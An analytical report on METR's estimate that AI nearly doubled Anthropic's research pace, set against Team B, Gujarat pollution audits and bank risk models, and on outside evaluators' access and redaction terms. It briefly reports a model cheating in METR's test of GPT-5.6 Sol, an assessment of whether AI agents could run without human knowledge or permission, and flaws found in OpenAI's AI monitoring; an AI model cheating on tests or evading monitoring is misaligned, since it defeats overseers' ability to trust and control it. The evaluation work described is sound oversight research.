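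Rodriguez also reports that Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to check the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. His check is helpful because it didn't rely on Anthropic's private data, but without that data he could not test the unreleased models that matter so much to the estimate.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the objection that Rodriguez considers strongest. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that, allowing for this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the example of an index that used to rise by 10 points a year, about 14 of the past year's 19 points would then come from the underlying pace and 5 from the jump. The index would be expected to rise by about 14 points the next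 year, unless there is another jump.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord. Compute can grow in large steps even if its average growth rate stays the same, and one large step within a year can make a short trend look steeper. Ord's adjustment, which removes the jump from only the recent period, would also make the acceleration look too small if earlier models benefited from unusually large training runs too.

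Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but readers can't check this. Shlegeris's reply could also be used against any objection to the public evidence. So Ord's criticism is still a good reason to doubt that the index alone establishes a doubling.

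### Easily graded tasks and real research

The benchmarks in the index consist of tasks that a computer program or another language model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that METR's estimate might therefore apply only to such tasks, and not to "messy" work where success is hard to define. As with Epoch AI's measures, progress on easily graded tasks may well be faster than progress on research as a whole.

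Naam makes a broader version of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than popular forecasts predicted.

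Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat benchmark progress as research progress. It is less relevant to METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the data come from other companies and because a model can fall well short of a forecast and still be improving faster than its predecessors did. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data of similar detail and quality. If it did, outsiders could test whether the doubling on benchmarks also appears in its staff's daily work.

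The index could also miss real progress. METR pointed out that AI's mathematics scores were not rising much faster than before, even as AI systems were starting to solve famous open problems. If the acceleration was itself increasing, the average over a year would also understate the pace in October.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Even if the estimate of 1.9 is right, AI's help may explain only part of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

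METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. Anthropic was using more computing power every year, but steady growth would produce steady progress. That growth would have had to speed up to explain the acceleration, and METR was confident that it had not. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR also heard in interviews that AI was helping researchers a great deal. One interviewee said staff had found promising research directions by giving Claude many ideas and seeing which ones worked.

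The timing also fits, but it is only weak evidence of AI's contribution. The acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours, but METR believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025. The fact that the acceleration continued is better evidence. METR's full argument for the 80% figure might be stronger, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

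Most of the help came from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR was told that fully autonomous work by models was not yet driving research, but it saw signs that such work would soon contribute more.

Staff reported the twelvefold productivity gain in informal Slack polls in October. It was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

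The size of the gap between individual and company-wide gains depends on what else limits the research. In the conversion that Kwa used, overall progress rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. A true twelvefold gain for every researcher would then speed up progress by

12^0.55 ≈ 3.9,

which is above even the 3 that METR said would not surprise it. In the other direction, an overall pace of 1.9 would require researchers to produce

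1.9^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.2

times as much. Staff therefore reported nearly four times the gain needed to explain the whole benchmark trend. They could have overrated AI's help, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. They might also have answered for the tasks on which AI helped most, or other limits on research might be tighter than Kwa assumed. METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling, but answers this imprecise would also have been consistent with 1.4 or 3.

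### Why the published figures differed

Anthropic published further estimates while METR was working. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5, according to thezvi, and its card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Together with METR's figure of 1.9, these estimates don't show that the acceleration rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in a few weeks. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound, so it is compatible with both later numbers. METR explained that its own figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

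| Estimate | What it describes | Main reason it differs from METR's 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| "Not yet" 2 (Anthropic, August) | Research speed compared with the speed without AI | Different definition, earlier models, no range given |
| 1.97 (METR's calculation) | One indicator in Anthropic's private report | Different indicator, earlier models |
| At least 1.5 (Opus 5.5 card) | Acceleration at Anthropic | Lower bound |
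| About 1.7 (Haiku 5.5 card) | Acceleration at Anthropic | Leaves out the newest internal models |
| 1.4 (METR) | Benchmark trend across all developers | Wider comparison group |
| 1.4 (Ord) | Benchmark trend without the Mythos jump | Different view of what counts as the underlying pace |
| About 12 (staff polls) | Individual productivity | Different quantity |

Apart from the polls, which measure something else, the largest differences came purely from method. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it changed the comparison group, and its most extreme alternatives were 1.1 and 2.9. Its published estimate of 1.9 was closer to Anthropic's 1.7 than to any of these alternatives, and the gap between the two companies' figures came from access to newer models.

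The sharpest public disagreement was about wording. Anthropic had written in private that its research might have accelerated by more than a factor of two, and in public that it had not yet reached that factor. Better benchmarks or statistics would not have resolved this discrepancy.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

METR's figure of 1.9 is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but the two use different baselines. METR compares the past year with the period just before it. Anthropic's policy defines the doubling relative to progress without significant AI help, using both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has sustained under that condition.

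METR's guess about AI's share makes the difference concrete. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase of 0.9, it added 0.72, and the pace without AI would be 1.18. AI therefore multiplied the pace by

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6,

which is well short of 2. With the same 80% share, the observed acceleration would have to be about 2.7 before AI had doubled the pace. That is still within the range that METR said would not surprise it.

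This calculation probably understates AI's effect, because AI had already helped researchers somewhat between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI had made research 10% faster in that period, the result would rise from 1.6 to about 1.7. The pace in October may also have been higher than the year's average. However, according to Infobae, METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace at some earlier time, doubling that pace would be harder.

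The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so Anthropic could cross the threshold before the measured pace had doubled. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

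Given all this, METR's word "plausible" seems well chosen. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further in a statement that thezvi quotes. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, it seemed to her that the company had already crossed the threshold. This doesn't conflict with METR's review, because she was giving a personal view of the situation in the autumn, and the review concerned the models that existed on 15 July. The calculation above suggests that her conclusion requires an estimate higher than 1.9, a larger share for AI, or an expectation of faster future progress. Any of these is possible, and the redacted evidence may support one of them.

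Sam McCandlish, replying for Anthropic, did not dispute METR's main findings. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also its Responsible Scaling Officer, so he shares the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. In his post, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking.

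Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in the latest filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had planned to have much stronger protections by this point, to make its models harder to steal and to let it monitor everything happening in its AI development.

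If Rodriguez's account is accurate, Anthropic changed its determination within months of telling the public that AI had not yet doubled its pace. This makes METR's judgement look reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the July models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had trained stronger models since then, and its new determination rested partly on future models. It is also unclear how much METR's work influenced the decision. A company selling shares has to be careful not to mislead investors about a fact this important, but rapid progress may also attract them.

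### Separate people, shared data

METR's staff did not work for Anthropic, but their estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's data and method. Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores, designed the index that combined them, and kept the records that METR used to rule out other causes. If the index contains too many coding tasks, as Todd suspected, both organisations probably overestimated the acceleration for the same reason.

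This limits how much we can learn from their agreement. Suppose two unbiased estimates each have a typical error of 0.3. If the errors are unrelated, the estimates will differ by about 0.34 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average difference falls to about 0.15. METR's 1.9 and the 1.97 it derived from Anthropic's private report differ by 0.07, which is unsurprising for two figures drawn from the same company's records. Counting them as two separate confirmations that the pace had nearly doubled would be a mistake.

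METR's interviews, alternative calculations and work on the causes of the acceleration went beyond the August report. But METR could have produced a more independent figure by running its own tasks on successive internal models, or by having Anthropic randomly assign which research projects could use the newest model. Random assignment would measure AI's contribution directly, so no one would have to guess its share of the acceleration. But it would also slow some of the company's research, and staff might refuse to work without AI, as programmers did in METR's follow-up trial.

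METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to thezvi, and neither had other outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and he said after the report that he had been seriously wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was causing a much larger speed-up than he had realised or expected. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also revised its predictions after the report.

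The surprise makes it less likely that METR found what it was looking for. The result also counts against assuming that outsiders estimate better. If METR's figure is roughly right, Anthropic's private estimate of just under two was much closer than Greenblatt's forecast, although he and Anthropic may not have meant exactly the same thing by a speed-up. Greenblatt had no stake in Anthropic's determination, but he lacked access to its unreleased models.

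thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, criticised forecasters for waiting until METR confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. They had some reason to wait, since both companies benefit when people believe that their AI is speeding up research. But the forecasters seem to have discounted the companies' statements too heavily. METR changed their minds even though much of its data came from Anthropic, because its staff had examined the data themselves and could describe the weaknesses of the estimate.

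## Whether rival teams estimated better in intelligence, auditing and banking

Unlike METR's and Anthropic's estimates, some older estimates could later be checked against the true answer. Historians now know how many bombers the Soviet Union built, engineers could measure what a factory chimney emitted, and banks found out which borrowers defaulted. These cases can therefore show whether the outsiders were more accurate, as well as whether they were more independent.

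### The CIA's Team B

US intelligence agencies wrote a joint annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces that could influence tens of billions of dollars in military spending. By the mid-1970s, critics thought, with some justification, that these estimates had been too low for a decade. Raymond Garthoff, who had once worked on such estimates, reviews the record in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the Soviet Union had 1,371. Even US Air Force intelligence, which usually gave higher numbers, had forecast only 600 to 900. A few years earlier, the agencies had grossly overestimated the same force.

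In August 1975, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business leaders, retired officers and other public figures, proposed a "competitive analysis" in which outsiders would study the same secret data as the intelligence agencies' analysts to see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, the director of the CIA, resisted. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976, and three outside panels studied Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. The panels became known as Team B, and the agencies' own analysts as Team A.

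Accounts differ on who chose the members. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the advisory board took an active role. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who chaired the objectives panel, gave a different account of that panel in *Team B* (1986). He wrote that the CIA ran the search and Bush appointed him. By his account, he then picked two members from a CIA list and proposed nine more, of whom the agency accepted seven, and he had never met anyone on the advisory board.

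Even by Pipes's account, the panel leaned toward a pessimistic view of Soviet power. Its members included Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Pipes described that agency as consistently more sombre than the CIA about Soviet power. Paul Nitze, another member, was a founder of the Committee on the Present Danger, which warned the public that US military strength was declining. CIA officials had also told Pipes to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

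### A good process and a worse number

The Senate committee thought the two technical panels were the most rewarding part of the exercise, because both sides listened to each other. The missile panel's subject, accuracy, is also the easiest to check. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land.

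In 1974, US agencies believed that the CEP of the newest Soviet missiles was no better than about 470 metres. Team B argued that the missiles were more accurate, and the official estimates after 1976 generally assumed about 400 metres. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared these figures with Soviet records, which put the CEP of those missiles at 650 to 700 metres. The official estimate had been wrong by about 200 metres, and the revision increased the error to about 250 to 300 metres.

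Accuracy mattered because it determined whether the Soviet Union could destroy US missiles in their underground silos. If misses scatter evenly around the target in a bell curve, the chance that a warhead lands within distance R is

1 − (1/2)^((R/CEP)²).

Suppose that a warhead must land within 400 metres to destroy a silo, and that the attacker sends two, whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then:

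| Source of the accuracy figure | CEP | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|
| US estimates after 1976 | 400 m | 75% |
| US estimate in 1974 | 470 m | 63% |
| Soviet records | 650–700 m | 36–41% |

In this example, both US figures greatly overstate the threat. Podvig points out that the revision was fairly small by itself, but the agencies went on to overestimate the next generation of missiles too. He calculates that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched the level US intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

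Team B may not have caused the revision. Garthoff writes that where later estimates seemed to follow its technical criticisms, the agencies were responding to new evidence. Its challenge still pushed in the wrong direction, although the committee considered the exchange constructive. The committee had judged only the procedure and did not try to decide who was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, rightly objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate, though Soviet records later counted against Team B.

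The air-defence panel is harder to judge. Official estimates had found Soviet air defences extensive but inadequate against US bombers. The Senate committee did not publish how the panel's findings differed, and Garthoff left them out of his comparison.

### What the Soviet Union wanted

The sharpest disagreement was about Soviet objectives. According to the official 1974 estimate, Soviet leaders had probably not firmly decided whether to accept parity with the United States or seek clear superiority. But Pipes's panel concluded in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that Soviet leaders regarded nuclear weapons as tools for winning a war. The panel also concluded that they might expect enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

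The panel also accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. As the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* summarised the charge, analysts had assumed both governments were so appalled by nuclear war that they wanted only enough weapons to deter it.

Some of the panel's claims were specific enough to check:

| Team B's claim in 1976 | What happened |
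|---|---|
| The Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile missile-defence system | It did not |
| It might upgrade its mobile SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It upgraded none |
| The civilian economy would not limit its strategic forces in the foreseeable future | It had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |
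| It might expect military superiority within ten years | Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament |

Garthoff concluded that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong, and that its corrections always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. He had reason to favour the official estimators, since he had been one of them and the CIA published his history, but this doesn't affect the bomber count.

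The panel's reasoning sometimes left no way to prove it wrong. US intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them. The panel treated this lack of evidence as ominous, but no such threat appeared.

### Pipes's defence

Pipes had a good argument about mirror-imaging, and Garthoff's history partly supports it. In early 1960, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. Garthoff blames this error largely on American planners, who thought of Europe as a secondary theatre and assumed that Soviet planners did too. The Center for American Progress attacked the panel in *It's Time to Bench Team B* but accepted that the CIA's estimate had been flawed.

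The panel was also right that the Soviet military planned to fight offensively if war came. Garthoff describes Soviet strategy in Europe as an all-out offensive. But how generals intend to fight a war is weak evidence that their government wants one or expects to win it. Podvig reports that senior Soviet officers, interviewed after the Cold War, strongly denied seeking the ability to strike first. Their testimony could be self-serving, but the missile records are consistent with it.

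Pipes believed that the exercise improved later estimates in every respect. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) likewise credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. In a letter replying to Pipes, Howard Stoertz, who had been in charge of the official estimate, agreed that the estimates had improved and gave the outside panels some credit for the greater attention to Soviet military doctrine. But he denied that the agencies had simply adopted the panels' views, and said the main reason for growing concern was new evidence of Soviet weapons programmes. Team B may therefore have helped analysts ask better questions, even though many of its own estimates were wrong.

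### Choosing outsiders for their opinions

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the membership of the objectives panel had "predetermined" its outcome. Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Pipes replied that his panel's members had argued fiercely and nearly written separate majority and minority statements. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the official view, since the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He suggested that a similar panel in 1962 would have included people who had doubted the "missile gap".

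Moynihan's argument justifies inviting sceptics, but not filling a panel with people who are all sceptical in the same direction. Team B's checkable claims erred in one direction, which suggests that the selection of its members introduced a new bias. The new bias did not fully replace the old one, because the official estimate continued alongside Team B's, and readers could have learned from comparing the two. On missile accuracy, however, both estimates erred in the same direction.

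The timing made this worse. The advisory board wanted the panel to correct the low forecasts of the 1960s, but Garthoff finds that by the mid-1970s the official estimates generally overstated the threat. He suggests that the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

The two sides met on 5 November 1976. Pipes recalled that a question from a member of his team left a young CIA analyst speechless. The agency had sent junior staff to face generals, professors and former senior officials, and the Senate committee criticised the mismatch. Team B clearly won the debate, but the audience learned little from that about how many bombers the Soviet Union would build.

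### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial gives much clearer evidence about independence, because researchers assign the working rules at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit regular pollution audits from outside firms, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

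About half of the 473 plants in the study kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Other technical staff later remeasured the same chimneys at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these re-checks.

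Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

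Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This change also suggests that many false readings were deliberate, since the same people could measure accurately when they had reason to. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about sincere bias, which persisted in the experiments by Moore and colleagues even when participants received a fixed fee.

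The trial also tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee, the re-checks or the bonus for accuracy. An industry that adopted central payment alone might get a much smaller improvement. The re-checks seem especially important, because an auditor who no longer depends on the plant for work could still save effort by inventing a reading.

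### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have had an incentive to make low estimates, much like the one that capability thresholds give AI developers. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate let the bank fund the loan with less of its shareholders' capital.

Under the Basel formula, a bank that estimates a lower chance of default needs less capital. Suppose a bank makes an ordinary €100 loan to a company for two and a half years, and would lose 45% of the money if the company defaulted. If the bank puts the chance of default within a year at 2%, it needs €9.19 of capital. If it estimates 1%, it needs €7.39, about a fifth less.

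*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared German banks' estimates with what happened to the loans. Banks moved to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved their models for one group of loans after another. A bank could therefore have some loans under the new rules and, at the same time, others under the old rules, which did not reward a low estimate. This let the researchers compare loans from the same bank in the same economic conditions.

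Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under the new rules, but those loans defaulted more often. The estimates that determined capital were too low by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The bias was larger at banks that had more to gain from it.

These banks also charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer. Their loan officers seem to have known about the risk and priced it in, though the figure given to the regulator left it out. The banks therefore had a better estimate of the risk than the one that determined how much capital they needed. Supervisors had approved the models, which suggests that reviews can miss this problem when they examine a model without comparing its predictions with outcomes.

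Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that US banks made separately for loans they had issued jointly. Because the loans were the same, differences in the estimates could not come from lending to different companies. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Their estimates also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates, which suggests that the estimates were less informative as well as more biased.

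This study shows how rival estimates can reveal a bias before anyone knows the outcome. A single low estimate might reflect a bank's private knowledge about the borrower, but that explanation is less convincing if the banks that most need low estimates keep producing them for borrowers they share with other banks.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

An organisation can also create disagreement by telling someone to argue against its preferred answer. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of earlier experiments on this practice. In a typical experiment, some participants received only an expert's recommendation, while others also received a critique from a devil's advocate. The critique led to better decisions on average. Team B's objectives panel used something closer to dialectical inquiry, in which a second adviser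 presents a complete alternative plan based on opposite assumptions. Schwenk did not find the same clear benefit from that method.

Real disagreement seems to stimulate people more than assigned disagreement. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played the part. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more original ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. In one version, the devil's advocate held the assigned view but was still less effective, apparently because the others knew the person was playing a role.

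*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001) found in a related experiment that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. An organisation might therefore become more confident in a bad estimate because it had assigned someone to argue against it.

The two sets of results are compatible because they use different comparisons. Schwenk's results show that an assigned critic is often better than none, while Nemeth's experiments suggest that a real dissenter is better still. Nemeth and her colleagues measured the number and variety of people's thoughts, not whether estimates became more accurate. A sincere dissenter may be more useful to listen to and still be wrong. Team B's members really did disagree with the CIA, but their forecasts were poor.

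### How far the lessons apply to AI

Estimates were most accurate where the assessor didn't depend on the company being assessed and someone else repeated the measurement. AI developers and evaluators could copy both conditions, but neither would work as well as it did in Gujarat. Two competent teams with the right equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but they may disagree about research acceleration simply because they chose different baselines. A re-check can catch dishonesty only if the first team has recorded what it measured and how, precisely enough for the second to repeat the measurement.

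The small number of evaluators is another difficulty. If a regulator re-checks a random fifth of all assessments, an auditor who carries out 20 a year has about a 1% chance of escaping every re-check (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01), while an evaluator who carries out two has a 64% chance. To deter AI evaluators as effectively, a regulator would probably have to re-check nearly every important assessment. Random assignment also offers less protection if only three organisations can do the work, because a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them.

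The bank studies suggest comparing the estimate that triggers an obligation with the estimates a company uses to make money. For an AI developer, these could include the productivity gains it assumes when it plans hiring, orders computing power or describes its prospects to investors. If a developer tells a reviewer that AI speeds up research by 1.5 times but budgets for 2.5, it should have to explain the difference. The comparison needs more care for AI developers than for banks, because a developer's business figures could be too high while its safety figures are too low.

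The banks' bias was also visible only because they had made so many loans. Suppose a bank puts the chance of default at 1% when it is really 2%. Among 100 loans, it will see two defaults on average, but a bank whose 1% estimate was correct would see two or more about 26% of the time. Among 10,000 loans, it will see 200 on average, and a bank whose estimate was correct would almost never see more than 130. These figures assume that defaults are independent. They actually cluster in recessions, so researchers need even more data. An AI developer makes only a few determinations a year, so even a large bias could go undetected for a long time.

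Team B's experience is easier to apply, because choosing a panel doesn't require a large market of evaluators. Whoever commissions a rival estimate of an AI capability can include people who expect a high result and people who expect a low one, and ask each for predictions with numbers and dates. The forecast of 500 bombers was badly wrong, but it was useful because anyone could check it in 1984. By contrast, the US intelligence agencies argued for more than a decade about what Soviet leaders wanted, and their evidence never settled the question.

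## Access, payment and publication rights of outside evaluators

Auditors of industrial plants in Gujarat became more honest once they no longer depended on the plants for work and someone re-checked their readings. Outside evaluators of AI models rarely work under such conditions. Developers choose them and usually agree the terms with them in private. Without an agreement, an outsider can't test an unreleased model or read a company's internal records.

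An agreement with outside evaluators has to specify who selects and pays them, what they may see, who chooses the question, who can edit or block the report, and who can end the work. A developer can give up one kind of control and keep another. Full access is of little use to the public if the developer can block the report, and even a report the developer can't edit or block is less useful if the developer chose an easy question.

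### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them, which experts consider a threat to independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In many of its newest agreements, OpenAI also approves each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Security checks are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use its approval power to keep out known critics. It might never have to reject anyone, because an evaluator that wants the work will tend to propose people it expects OpenAI to accept.

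KSL reports that donations fund METR, which lets it refuse payment for its risk assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are among the companies that have given it access and free tokens. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Refusing fees removes one kind of dependence, but access is harder to replace than money, since only a company can provide access to its own records, while another donor could make up for a lost fee.

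In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. METR let companies withdraw without public notice, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question.

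METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission is better evidence of pressure on evaluators than an outsider's suspicion would be, because it reflects badly on METR. Companies didn't have to make threats, since METR already knew it would want to work with them again.

### Vetoes and redactions

A publication veto lets the developer stop a report altogether. A redaction right lets it remove specified information, so the evaluator can publish a conclusion but perhaps not the evidence for it. Agreements made in 2026 combined these powers in different ways:

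| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | Developer's control over publication | Could evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spring review of Anthropic's research section | Unpublished material behind the report | General veto, which Anthropic did not use | There were none |
| Frontier Risk Report by METR, May | Four companies' best internal models and other private information | No approval of the report, but companies cleared their own private information and could leave silently | METR noted only those it considered highly relevant |
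| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | No |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Main conclusions free, most key evidence redacted | Yes |
| Anthropic's tier 1, October | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication | No right announced |
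| Anthropic's tier 2, October | More information than in tier 1 | No approval needed, but redactions allowed | Yes, and they may challenge them |
| Anthropic's tier 3 (METR), October | Nearly what an employee can see | Similar to tier 2 | Yes, and they may challenge them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Selected models, data and pre-approved staff | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

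The amount a company removes from a review is a poor guide to how much power it had. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's spring review but removed nothing. In the autumn, METR was free to publish its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Readers can check more of the spring review, probably because a staff survey is less sensitive than the details of how a company improves its models. Even an unused veto can influence a report, if evaluators soften criticism they expect the company to block. METR's long list of objections suggests this was not a large problem in the spring.

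OpenAI had similar control over METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but a communications department also looks after the company's reputation. METR still reported how often the model cheated, so the approval rule didn't keep out every embarrassing result, but readers can't know whether it kept out others.

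For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies had no right to approve the public text. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. But any of them could have left at any point before clearing its private information. Silent exits can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose a quarter of companies have a serious problem, and half of those leave when they learn what the evaluators have found. Among the companies that remain, the share with a serious problem is

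0.125 / 0.875 ≈ 14%.

Readers couldn't correct for this, because they wouldn't know that anyone had left.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test a closer form of access. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the organisations could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out something important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

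The terms of METR's acceleration assessment were better in this respect because they allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

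A second outside group could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted evidence and saying whether it supports METR's conclusion. Anthropic has already allowed something similar for its own claims. In March it showed METR the full text of its sabotage report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered both the argument and the redactions for the public version. But Anthropic would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets.

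Developers can also influence when a report appears. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but a capability estimate gives the developer nothing to patch. If an evaluator concludes that a model has crossed a threshold and the developer disagrees, a delay could let the developer release the model before the public learns of the disagreement.

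### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, evaluators have nearly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October, along with its two lower tiers. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA.

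Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when the need is great enough.

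METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who can catch the team's mistakes.

Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set before seeing the findings. But Clubic notes that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. Outsiders need such details to work out how much of an acceleration comes from AI, so even narrow redactions could remove the evidence for an estimate.

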